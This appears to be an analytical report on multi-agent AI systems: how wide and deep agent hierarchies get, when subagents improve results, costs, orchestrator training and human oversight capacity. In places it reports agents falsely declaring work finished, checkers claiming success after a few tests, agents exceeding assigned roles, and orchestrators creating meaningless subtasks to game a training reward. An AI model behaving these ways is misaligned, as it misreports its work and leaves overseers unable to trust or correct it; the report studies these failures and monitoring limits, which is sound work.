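The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Copilot data ends three days before Claude Code first allowed nested subagents, and Cursor's browser and the C compiler are from early 2026. Models have since improved, and developers have changed what their products permit and when they instruct agents to delegate.

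### The typical run, the heavy user and the largest run

The typical coding session probably has no subagents, or a few in a single layer. This is a judgement based on the low overlap in Copilot, Codex's rule against unrequested delegation, and the fact that only a minority of repositories define subagents. There is even less evidence about other kinds of work.

A heavy user in autumn 2026 might have five to ten agents available, with one or two layers below a coordinating agent. Groth quotes another developer who has up to ten running on most days. The number working at a given moment can be much lower, as it was in Zehentleitner's project.

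The largest single hierarchy with a documented structure is Cursor's, which had about 300 agents at once and a depth of at least 2. OpenAI's 10,000 agents would be more than 30 times as wide if they all belonged to one hierarchy. Depth is the least documented dimension. Claude Code has allowed three layers by default since July, but there are no public data on how often its users reach even the second.

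## When do more agents or more layers improve results?

More agents tend to help when a task splits into mostly independent parts, or when it involves more material than one agent can handle well. They tend to make results worse when each step depends on the last. In both cases, they usually cost more. There is much less evidence on extra layers, because most controlled comparisons compare one agent with a single layer of subagents.

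### Where the gains come from

Agents can save time by working in parallel. In the audit of 60 route handlers, six subagents with ten handlers each could finish in little more than the time one agent needs for ten. But the main benefit may be thoroughness. Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* puts thoroughness first because several agents can search more widely than one. It adds that such systems often take longer overall because they do much more computation.

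Separate context windows also reduce the irrelevant text each agent has to process. Anthropic's example is a customer-support agent that has to look up orders while it diagnoses a technical fault. Each lookup might add more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the agent's context window. A subagent can do the lookup and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. After 20 lookups, the main agent would have taken in at most 2,000 tokens instead of more than 40,000.

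Giving each agent a shorter task reduces the mistakes that build up over long sessions. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes "agentic laziness", in which Claude declares a job finished after, for example, 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It also describes "goal drift", the gradual loss of details from the original request. Drift gets worse when the harness summarises a long conversation to free up space, because the summary may leave out an instruction such as "don't change the database". A script that starts one agent per item reduces both problems, because its loop covers all 50 items whatever any one agent reports, and every agent gets fresh instructions.

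Simple parts of a task can go to a cheaper model, which offsets some of the cost of extra tokens. Suppose a team of agents uses four times as many tokens as a single agent, and 90% of them are used by subagents whose model costs a fifth as much per token. The team then costs 4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.12 times as much as the single agent, compared with four times as much if every agent used the expensive model.

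A strong orchestrator can get good results from weaker subagents. *Single Agent vs Multi-Agent* (2026) describes a test Anthropic published in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on complex research tasks. Since Sonnet 4 was the weaker model, the gain must have come from the arrangement or from the extra tokens the team used. Tokens probably explain a good part of it, because Anthropic's own account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

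Independent checking can improve results even when the task is small. Claude tends to prefer its own findings when it judges them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a separate checker has no record of the first agent's assumptions or the approaches it rejected, so it may notice problems that familiarity would hide. Checking also needs little context. For example, a checker can run a program's tests without an explanation of why another agent wrote the program that way.

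*The agent mesh illusion*, a blog post otherwise critical of multi-agent systems, makes an exception for coding systems in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third fixes the faults. It reports that these systems scored 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, against 65% for single agents using the same model.

Anthropic's main worry about checking agents is that they run one or two tests, see them pass, and declare success. It advises developers to require the full test suite and to include inputs that should fail. Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each catch 70% of errors together miss 9% if they work independently, but 30% if both run the same model and overlook exactly the same errors. This matters more as agents take over reviewing code as well as writing it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code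 team thinks about verification*, says Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

### What extra agents cost

Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It attributes the difference to agents holding copies of the same context, exchanging messages to coordinate, and writing summaries for each handoff.

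Splitting work among agents can in principle reduce the total number of tokens processed. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole context window again each time. If one agent audits 60 handlers in 60 calls and each handler adds 5,000 tokens, it processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 60), or about 9.2 million tokens. Six agents with ten handlers each would process about 1.7 million between them, because no window grows beyond 50,000 tokens. In practice, the subagents more than use up this saving by loading the same instructions and helper files, repeating each other's searches, and often investigating more than a single agent would have.

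Coordination messages can take up a large share of the tokens a system uses. In one Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. *When the Generalist Beats the Specialists* (tianpan.co, 2026) puts the share at 37% in an analysis of production systems, though the figure surely varies with how developers divide the work. The same article estimates a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds per handoff. That hardly matters in a 20-minute coding task, but a customer waiting for a reply might notice the delay from several handoffs.

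Conflicting edits caused trouble in the Bun translation and other large projects described earlier. Giving each agent its own copy of the code prevents them from overwriting each other's files, but someone or something still has to merge the copies, and the agents can still make conflicting decisions. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports a conversation with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, illustrates this with a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the background while another builds the bird, neither can see the other's style choices, so both can follow their instructions and still produce parts that don't match.

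Handoffs lose information because the sender has to decide in advance what the receiver will need. An agent that writes tests for a feature it didn't build may not know why the code handles an odd case as it does. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs rather than by job title. The agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, since it already has the context. But separate agents can research the Asian and European markets, because neither needs the other's notes.

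Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined how these costs turn into failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Expert annotators read records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, covering poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Some agents went beyond their assigned roles, and others carried on without asking for information they lacked. *The agent mesh illusion* reports that better prompts and a new team structure improved one system, ChatDev, by 14%, but it was still far from ready for production. ChatDev and similar systems gave agents the roles of a software company, so the study is good evidence that assigning such roles doesn't make agents coordinate. It is poor evidence about how often current systems fail, because the models were much weaker than today's.

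### Teams compared with single agents

The largest reported gain in a recent coding test comes from Anthropic. To demonstrate dynamic workflows in Claude Managed Agents in October 2026, the company hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run (20% to 39%), while the workflow consistently found 66 (94%), according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, a Chinese news report on the launch (杨, 2026).

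Bug-hunting in a large codebase suits delegation unusually well. The codebase is far too large for one agent to read carefully, the files can be divided among agents, and most findings don't affect the others. Anthropic also chose the example to promote a product, and the reported results leave out the cost, the number of agents and the number of false alarms, which a buyer would want to know.

A fairer test would give the single agent the same token budget, so that it could audit the code several times and pool its findings. Suppose each run finds 20 of the 70 bugs, every bug is equally easy to find, and the runs are independent. Nine runs would then find 70 × (1 − (50/70)⁹), or about 67 bugs, as many as the workflow found. Real bugs differ in difficulty, so repeated runs would keep finding the easy ones and the total found would be lower. Still, some of the workflow's advantage could come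 from auditing the code more times, which doesn't require an orchestrator.

*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Logic bugs violate the implicit rules of how a program should behave.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) provides a more complete comparison. Vals AI, which tests AI models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as the lead of a team with up to five subagents at once, at two levels of reasoning effort. The subagents could not start subagents of their own. Other AI agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and the score was the average share of tests passed.

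| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per app, alone → team | Median time, alone → team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 min |

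Only the first gain, 7.3 points, was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The Opus team's 3.4-point gain at maximum effort might be real (95% interval −1.4 to +8.3), but it cost almost $100 per application.

Adding a team was only one way to improve the score by spending more. Raising Sol's effort from medium to maximum improved its score by 11.4 points, compared with 7.3 for adding a team, though it cost more and took three times as long. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, which was both better and cheaper than Sol alone at maximum effort. Comparing a team only with the same model working alone can therefore overstate the team's value for money.

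Most of the extra cost came from repeated context. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead read a median of 17 million, while the single agent read 55 million. The two multi-agent medians add up to about 4.4 times the single agent's figure, which is within Anthropic's estimate of 3 to 10 times.

The teams differed in speed because the leads organised the work differently. Sol usually divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus first wrote a contract specifying how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. The contract probably reduced conflicts, but working in waves leaves less to do in parallel. Opus's teams were slower than single agents at both levels of effort.

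*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, covered a wider range of tasks and found that results differed more sharply by task. It compared single agents with four kinds of team, including agents that worked independently, agents under an orchestrator, and peers that talked to one another. The study tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with matched tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question separately, a team with an orchestrator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. tianpan.co cites the same range in its case for single agents.

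The fixed budget helps explain the losses, because agents couldn't use the tokens they spent on coordination for the task itself. A company that paid for five times the tokens might avoid part of the loss, but it would still be paying more to split up work that is hard to divide.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task set. The planted-bug test fits this pattern, since one agent found at most 39% of the bugs. The Vals AI test fits less well, because Sol scored 77.6% alone and still gained significantly from a team, although its budget was not fixed and the other three pairs showed no clear gain. The threshold is best read as a tendency across the study's benchmarks. A stronger single agent leaves less for a team to add, so the benefit on any given task should shrink as models improve. Teams may help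 again as people move on to harder tasks.

*MS-Eval* judged that nearly half of its workplace tasks needed no subagents, so an agent has to know when not to delegate as well as how to divide a task.

### Why wide teams need middle managers

A simple model shows how a team that is too wide can create a need for another layer. Let T be the time a team takes, where one agent working alone would take 1. If p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, n is the number of workers, and c is the time the orchestrator spends coordinating each worker, then

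T = (1 − p) + p/n + cn.

The three terms are the time for sequential work, parallel work and coordination. Adding workers shortens the parallel work but lengthens coordination. The numbers below assume that 90% of the work is parallel (p = 0.9) and that the orchestrator spends a thousandth of the original time on each worker (c = 0.001). These values are illustrative, not measured.

The best width for a flat team is √(p/c) = √900 = 30 workers. T is then 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.16, which makes the team about 6.3 times as fast as one agent. With 100 workers, the parallel work shrinks to 0.009, but coordination grows to 0.1. The team is now only 4.8 times as fast as one agent, because the orchestrator has become the bottleneck.

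Ten middle managers with ten workers each would reduce total coordination time from 0.1 to 0.02. The main agent takes 0.01 to coordinate the managers, which then take another 0.01 to coordinate their own workers in parallel.

| Arrangement | Depth | Total subagents | Speed compared with one agent | Time for a 10-hour task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 30 workers | 1 | 30 | 6.3 times | 96 min |
| 100 workers | 1 | 100 | 4.8 times | 125 min |
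| 10 managers with 10 workers each | 2 | 110 | 7.8 times | 77 min |
| 5 managers, 25 submanagers, 125 workers | 3 | 155 | 8.2 times | 73 min |

Adding a second layer saves 19 minutes compared with the best flat team. Adding a third saves only four more minutes and requires 45 extra agents. No arrangement can be more than ten times as fast, because a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence. So even if tasks keep getting larger, the model gives reason to expect two layers well before four or five.

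It also leaves out the time managers spend reading their instructions, planning and writing a report. If that adds more than 19 minutes to the 10-hour task, the flat team of 30 is faster.

Most tasks may be much less parallel than the example. In the Vals AI test, the largest speed-up was Sol's at maximum effort, from 38.4 to 27.6 minutes, or about 1.4 times. For a team of five, the model produces that result when p is only about 0.35. The speed-up could also have been small because the team did more work than the single agent. With p at 0.35 and c unchanged, the best flat team is 1.45 times as fast as one agent and a well-chosen team with middle managers is 1.49 times as fast, so a second layer would hardly be worth adding.

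Scripts can also reduce the need for managers, because they leave the orchestrator much less to do for each worker. If scripts cut c to a tenth of its value in the first example, the best flat team has 95 workers and is 8.4 times as fast as one agent, which is faster than even the three-layer tree in the table. Wide teams therefore need to reduce the work of coordination, and they can do so with either scripts or another layer of agents. Claude Code's workflows use scripts and allow up to 1,000 agents in a single layer.

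Managers have a clearer advantage over scripts when coordination requires judgement. A script can hand out 4,000 files, but it has to start an agent to judge whether two findings contradict each other or whether part of the task needs a new approach.

### What an extra layer can lose

Every layer adds handoffs. If each one preserves 90% of the information that matters, instructions that pass through three layers arrive with 0.9³, or about 73%, of it intact. If reports lose information at the same rate on the way back up, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, survives the round trip.

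In the example, the flat team of 30 has one handoff in each direction and loses 19% of the information. Ten teams of ten have two handoffs in each direction and lose 34%, although the second layer makes them about a quarter faster. The extra loss may be acceptable in a search through thousands of files, where each finding stands alone, but it could ruin a redesign in which many small requirements have to fit together.

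The 90% figure is an assumption, and small changes in it greatly affect the result. At 98% per handoff, the round trip through three layers keeps 89%. Agents can avoid compounding losses if each layer reads the original specification instead of its parent's summary, or if workers save their full results where the main agent can open them. Both methods use more tokens. Giving every agent access to the original request probably helps a deep hierarchy more than slightly improving the summaries would.

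In this model, fidelity is the share of *useful* information that survives, since subagents are meant to discard the rest. Nobody can measure it until they know which information turned out to be useful.

Few experiments vary only the number of layers. The Vals AI test didn't allow nesting, and the workflows in Claude Code can't nest. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to testing whether more layers help. Its method keeps a very long text in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. The model writes code to inspect the text and can call a language model on selected pieces. In principle those calls could split their pieces further, but the main experiments stopped at one level of recursion. Those experiments support breaking up long inputs, but they don't show that a second or third level helps.

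Some evidence favours hierarchies over groups of equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a defined result, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Cursor had a similar experience when it replaced equal agents with planners and workers. But these cases show the value of having an agent in charge, which one layer already provides.

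A proper test of depth would add or remove only the managers, keeping the model, tasks, token budget and number of workers the same. Until someone publishes results from such a test for current models, the case for deep hierarchies rests mostly on arithmetic and on individual projects that used them.

### The case for a single agent

The argument for using one agent predates most of today's coding products. Neubig made it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o was a leading model, drawing on experience with OpenHands, an open-source framework for software agents. Neubig's example of a multi-agent system was CodeR, which had a manager, a reproducer that recreated the bug, a fault localiser that found the relevant files, an editor and a verifier.

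This structure has to suit the problem in advance. The verifier can't search for other relevant files if it needs to, because only the fault localiser has the search tools. If the fault localiser passes on a summary, the editor may lack a detail it needs. Developers also have to maintain five sets of instructions. Neubig proposed giving one capable model all the tools and either combining the instructions or retrieving the relevant ones for each task.

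Long instructions were a weakness of that proposal, since they cost money and could distract the model. Newer methods load them only when needed. A "skill" is a folder of instructions that an agent opens when a task matches the skill's description, and tool search lets an agent find a tool without reading every tool's definition. Anthropic says tool search can cut token use by up to 85% and help agents choose better tools. One agent can now load specialist knowledge that used to be a reason to create a separate subagent.

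Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published on 22 October, recommends that many business customers fold routers, planners and subject specialists back into the main agent. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or one agent with a huge prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company struggled to keep a consistent tone across a dozen specialists in its customer-facing agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the advice, another company measured roughly twice the speed of its multi-agent system after making this change.

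Many of those hierarchies followed the company's organisation chart. Each department built a subagent for its own products and measured how well that subagent did, but no one measured the customer's overall experience. The hierarchies' depth and width reflected the number of departments rather than the needs of the task.

The comparisons come from unnamed customers, and Anthropic has not published the comparisons' full design or data. Companies that asked for help were probably more likely to have badly designed systems. But Anthropic's advice to use fewer tokens is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's short-term commercial interest in selling them.

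Anthropic gave this advice less than two weeks after promoting workflows with up to 1,000 agents, but the advice and the workflows apply to different kinds of work. A customer asking about an invoice and a late delivery needs one coherent answer, and splitting the conversation between specialists adds handoffs without saving much time. A search for bugs in 116,000 lines of code involves many similar jobs that agents can do separately. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work, for checking, and for tasks where irrelevant context measurably lowers performance.

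Better models should weaken some reasons to delegate more than others. An agent that can work reliably with more text and more tools has less need to hand off research or call a specialist, but parallel work will still save time. Some reasons to separate agents don't depend on ability. Neubig accepted that separate agents make sense when one has access to privileged information or when they act for different people. For example, an agent that reads messages from strangers may need to be kept apart from one that can issue refunds.

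## What is pushing depth and width up, and what holds them down?

Most of the causes that are growing stronger increase width. Agents can complete longer tasks, the price of a given level of performance keeps falling, and some developers now train models to direct several agents at once. These changes make running many agents more useful or more affordable, but they add layers of delegation only slowly.

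The table ranks the causes by how much they probably affected hierarchies during 2026, with the strongest first in each direction. The order is a judgement, because no one has measured the effects separately.

| Cause | Direction | Acts on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents that can complete longer tasks | Up, if people also hand over bigger jobs | Width, and depth more slowly |
| Cheaper AI | Up | Mainly width |
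| Training in how to coordinate agents | Up | Mainly width |
| Work that is too small or too sequential to split | Down | Both |
| Bills and usage limits | Down | Mainly width |
| The need for human guidance | Down | Both |
| Larger context windows and better single agents | Down | Mainly depth |

### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much work an agent can do by its time horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

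From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days on average. By early 2026 it was doubling about every 3.5 months, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, a news report on an analysis by a METR researcher. At that rate it grows about 11-fold in a year. The same report describes an even faster rise, from 5-hour to 12-hour tasks in ten weeks, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

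If the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 70 in nine months, or almost nine working days. This extrapolation roughly fits what one laboratory has seen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

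Longer horizons can increase or reduce delegation. Suppose an orchestrator splits a job into pieces no longer than the horizon. A 40-hour job then needs eight pieces at a horizon of five hours, four at 12 hours and one at 70 hours. If people kept giving agents the same jobs, delegation would shrink. The job would have to grow to 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to make eight full pieces at a horizon of 70 hours.

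In practice, each piece has to be much shorter than the horizon, the task length at which an agent fails half the time. If eight pieces all have to succeed and each has a 50% chance, the job succeeds only 0.4% of the time. For the job to succeed 80% of the time, each piece needs about a 97% chance. An orchestrator can get closer to 97% by using shorter pieces or by adding checks and retries, and both tend to take more agents.

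People at OpenAI seem to be giving agents much more to do. Willison reads the company's chart as showing that the median researcher's coding agents used about $50 of computing a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once, counting subagents, was also rising.

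Willison guesses that the jump in spending that began in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model roughly quadrupled spending within weeks, which is the main reason to rank capability above price here. But OpenAI's researchers are unusual users because they help build the tools and presumably don't pay for them. Spending also rises when a single agent works for longer, so the figures are only indirect evidence about width.

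Relying on one agent also takes disproportionately more tokens as jobs get longer. In the earlier audit example, doubling the number of route handlers to 120 would roughly quadruple the tokens that one agent processes, from 9.2 million to about 36 million. Twelve subagents with ten handlers each would together process about 3.3 million, twice the total for six.

Depth grows much more slowly with the size of a job. If each coordinator can manage ten agents, one layer is enough for ten pieces of work, two layers for 100 and three for 1,000. Each extra layer is needed only when the job becomes ten times as large relative to what one agent can do.

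### Training models to delegate

An agent that is good at long tasks may still be bad at dividing them. It may start 50 subagents for a simple question or do everything itself when ten could have shared the work. Developers can write instructions on how many subagents to start, or train the model to decide.

Moonshot AI trains Kimi's orchestrator with parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to make the choices that led to high rewards more often. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* explains that PARL trains only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents unchanged.

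Keeping the subagents fixed during training avoids a problem called credit assignment. If a team returns a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have split the task badly or a subagent may have misread a web page, and the final score doesn't show which. With the subagents fixed, training can only change how the orchestrator delegates.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

- the quality of the final result
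- how much of the work really ran in parallel
- the share of subtasks that the subagents completed

Moonshot added the second and third parts to prevent two failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator gives all the work to one subagent. In "fake parallelism", it creates meaningless subtasks to raise its score.

Moonshot also counts "critical steps", which include only the slowest subagent's steps at each stage. Suppose four subagents take 10, 12, 9 and 30 steps. The total is 61, but the stage counts as 30 because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest one. If the orchestrator divides the same work into 15, 15, 15 and 16 steps, the stage counts as 16. Adding ten subagents with pointless tasks would not lower the count. The orchestrator therefore learns to look for the division that finishes soonest.

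Moonshot reports that K2.6, which can use up to 300 subagents, completes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The January launch announcement for K2.5, which could use up to 100, gave the same figure. So tripling the limit brought no reported gain in speed, perhaps because few tasks can use that many subagents or because Moonshot reused the older measurement.

The gain also depends on the task. In large-scale searches, critical steps fell by a factor of 3 to 4.5. On BrowseComp they fell by a factor of about 1.7 (40%), while accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.3%.

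*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of orchestrators, also suggests that greater width doesn't always mean greater speed. It measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once of the models tested but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some of the difference was due to how well the orchestrator avoided waiting and repeated work.

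Avalon-M1, the model that learned to work as a CEO with up to eight specialists, shows that subagents can learn too. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained all the agents together on the organisation's total reward, without trying to work out what each had contributed. Each task had a time limit, so working in parallel helped whenever it earned more reward before the deadline.

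Training seems to have determined whether a team did better or worse than a single agent. After training, a team with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16, though it did no better on coding. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation without this training, each scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks than it did alone.

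Most of the gain in quality came from using more tokens. A single agent allowed to think for longer, with the same number of output tokens as the team, recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team's clearer advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time, by the researchers' estimate. Training of this kind should therefore increase width most where people want results quickly.

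Its effect on depth is less certain. The lead engineers described earlier formed a middle layer that no one had designed, which suggests that a large enough team may develop managers by itself. But training also moved the teams away from dividing software by component, which fell from 71% to 36% of opening plans. Pipelines in which agents build, test and review in turn rose from 22% to 49%. Agents in a pipeline often have to wait for one another, so better coordination doesn't always mean more agents working at once.

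#### Epoch AI's prediction

The research group Epoch AI expected much of this in August 2025. Its *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argued that developers would stop fixing each agent's role in advance and train models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide the work. Epoch AI expected major laboratories might announce such training within a year or two.

Moonshot announced PARL five months later, so the central prediction came true early. The laboratories Epoch AI had in mind, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have been less open. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its sample whose maker had explicitly disclosed such training for the orchestrator, though others may do it without disclosing it.

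The prediction that fixed set-ups would disappear has only partly come true. Claude now writes a new script for each workflow and chooses the roles itself. But Anthropic still advises it on how many agents to use, and OpenAI still tells Codex not to use subagents without permission. The companies evidently don't yet trust the models to judge when delegation is worthwhile.

### Capacity and price

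*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index Li designed to include memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

Memory matters because a running agent's context takes up space on the chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain this memory and force operators to move some data to slower storage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it had 128,000.

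This 40-fold difference favours splitting a long task among agents with short contexts. The real advantage is probably smaller, because agents can reuse much of their earlier input from a cache instead of processing it again.

Demand may be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens grew about tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, though the demand figure relies on rough indicators such as the number of tokens Google processes. The shortage reaches users through prices and usage limits, but it wouldn't directly limit the size of one hierarchy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run on cheap models, so even OpenAI's 10,000 would be a tiny share.

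So far, the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks and found that the price fell 13-fold per year. For example, in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

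Chips account for a small part of this decline. Their performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). Better models, better software and competition probably explain most of the rest. The decline also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Someone who always uses the best model may see no fall in price. Prices also differ widely between models at any one time. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that $300 a day, reportedly the most that some Apple engineers could spend, would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is about $60 and $12 per million output tokens, presumably including the cost of input.

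#### How many agents a fixed budget buys

The number of agents a budget buys is

N = B/(p × t),

where B is the budget, p is the average price per token and t is the number of tokens each agent uses. Suppose a company spends $60 on a task, a million tokens cost $2 on average, and each agent uses 3 million. Each agent then costs $6, and the budget buys ten.

The table shows how many agents the same $60 would buy a year later, rounded down. It assumes that the price of performance falls only because the price per token falls, which is a simplification, because models can also become cheaper by using fewer tokens.

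| Change in price | Same tokens per agent | 3 times as many | 10 times as many |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No change (always the newest model) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 4.7-fold fall (an older level of performance) | 47 | 15 | 4 |
| 13-fold fall (the average) | 130 | 43 | 13 |

If each agent's job grows about as fast as the time horizon, the right-hand column roughly describes the company. Even with the average fall in price, it can then afford only 13 agents instead of ten. The number rises much more if the jobs stay the same size, as they might when each agent checks one file. Falling prices should therefore add the most agents to wide layers of cheap subagents with small, repetitive jobs.

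Tokens per agent can grow quickly because agents reread so much. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that the agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen. Providers usually charge less for this text when it is cached, so the cost rises more slowly than the token count.

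### What holds hierarchies back

Much everyday work is too small to split. The median Copilot session described earlier lasted 4.2 minutes, and briefing a subagent would take up a good part of that. The small size of these tasks probably explains the low level of delegation in ordinary use better than any product limit does.

Larger jobs may have to be done in sequence. In 2025, Epoch AI believed that most economically relevant tasks could be split into parts that need little shared context, but it called the true proportion an open question. A more cautious report from July 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that limits on parallel work could slow progress even if AI research had millions of virtual researchers. Cheaper agents don't remove this limit, because an agent can't start work that depends on another agent's result until that result is ready.

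Cost is a more immediate limit for heavy users, and it is hard to predict because the orchestrator, rather than the person paying, often decides how many agents to start. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of tokens a day in August, over ten times the median.

Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, had an even larger bill. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes his fleet of 100 agents, which cost about $13,000 each per month. Optimisation could cut that to about $3,000 each, but the fleet would still cost about $300,000 a month. Few companies would let an agent start 100 others at that price without approval.

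Subscriptions make the bill predictable but usually limit use. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 because a small number of people were running Claude around the clock, and GitHub at one point stopped accepting new Copilot subscribers. A weekly limit restricts the total amount of work, so a wide hierarchy reaches it sooner. If a plan allowed 100 hours of agent work a week, 20 agents running at once would use up the allowance in five hours.

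Agents also still need guidance on long tasks. Over six months, more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully for OpenAI's researchers involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have been optional, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without one. At that rate, an orchestrator that gave ten such tasks to subagents could expect at least five to involve help from it or from a person. Each extra layer also puts the subagent further from the person who knows what the task is for.

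Larger context windows and better single agents weaken some of the original reasons to delegate. Kimi's launch announcement cites context windows filling up as a main reason for building Agent Swarm. A larger window takes longer to fill, although long contexts remain expensive to run.

The effect on depth may be stronger, because an orchestrator with a larger window can manage more subagents directly. Suppose each subagent returns a 2,000-token report. An orchestrator with room for 100,000 tokens of reports can read 50, and may need managers to summarise any beyond that. With room for 500,000 tokens, it can read 250. A team of 200 would then no longer need a second layer, and the first layer could grow from 50 subagents to 200.

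## How many agents can people and their monitoring tools oversee?

Judging by studies of programmers and drone pilots, a person can closely follow about three to ten agents at a time. Larger hierarchies depend on automated checks, with people handling only the cases escalated to them. In Anthropic's tests, these checks stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did, but they still miss some, and the number they miss grows with the number of agents.

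Oversight capacity is the rate at which people or tools can examine agents' actions well enough to stop a bad one. Someone who clicks "approve" 500 times an hour without reading the requests has almost no oversight capacity.

### The escalation arithmetic

Suppose each agent escalates e decisions an hour and a person needs m minutes for each. The most agents that person can serve is

N = 60/(e × m).

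If each agent escalates three decisions an hour and each decision takes one minute, 20 agents fill a person's whole hour. For one person to oversee 1,000 agents, the rate has to fall to 0.06 escalations per agent per hour, or about one every 17 hours.

| Agents | Escalations per agent per hour, at 1 minute each | At 5 minutes each |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 3 | 0.6 |
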